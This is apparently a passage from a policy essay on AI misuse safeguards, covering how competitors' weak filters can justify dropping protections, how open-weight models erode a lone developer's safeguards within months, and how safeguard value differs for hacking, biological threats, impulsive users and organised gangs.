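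Competitors can also use each other's gaps to justify dropping their own protections. In the five-model example, each of the four careful developers can truthfully say that its filter stops only 5 attempts in 100. If all four drop their filters for that reason, all 100 attempts succeed. That also gives the laggard less reason to improve, because adding a filter would stop 54 attempts if the others kept theirs but only 5 if they had dropped them. The companies' competitor clauses create the same risk.

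Under a fixed limit on total danger, a rival's careless release uses up part of the allowance instead of becoming an excuse for the next one. The drawback is that a company may have to hold back a model that would change very little by itself.

### Which misuses a lone safeguard stops

One developer's safeguard helps most when no unprotected model can do the same task, as in the last column of the table. Only the newest abilities meet this condition, and the estimates above suggest that in hacking they do so for roughly four to seven months. Once an open-weight model catches up, blocked users can switch to it, and that option is permanent. Open-weight models have long been capable of older tasks, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email.

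The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. Software makers can repair many flaws in a few months. Preparing for a new biological threat takes longer, and even the new American policy on DNA screening does not take full effect until October 2027. A few months would therefore allow less preparation against biological weapons, although postponing an attack that could kill thousands of people has great value in itself. The estimates for hacking also may not apply to biological weapons, since UK AISI warns against extending them to other abilities.

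Safeguards that other developers lack should also work fairly well against people who act on impulse, such as someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate and already has an image tool open. They do least against organised criminals who want something AI models have long been able to do, because a gang can afford to run a downloaded model on its own computers. Blocking a gang may even make it harder to catch, since the developer can no longer see its requests. A company may do more good by watching the gang's account for a while and reporting it to the police than by refusing the first suspicious request.
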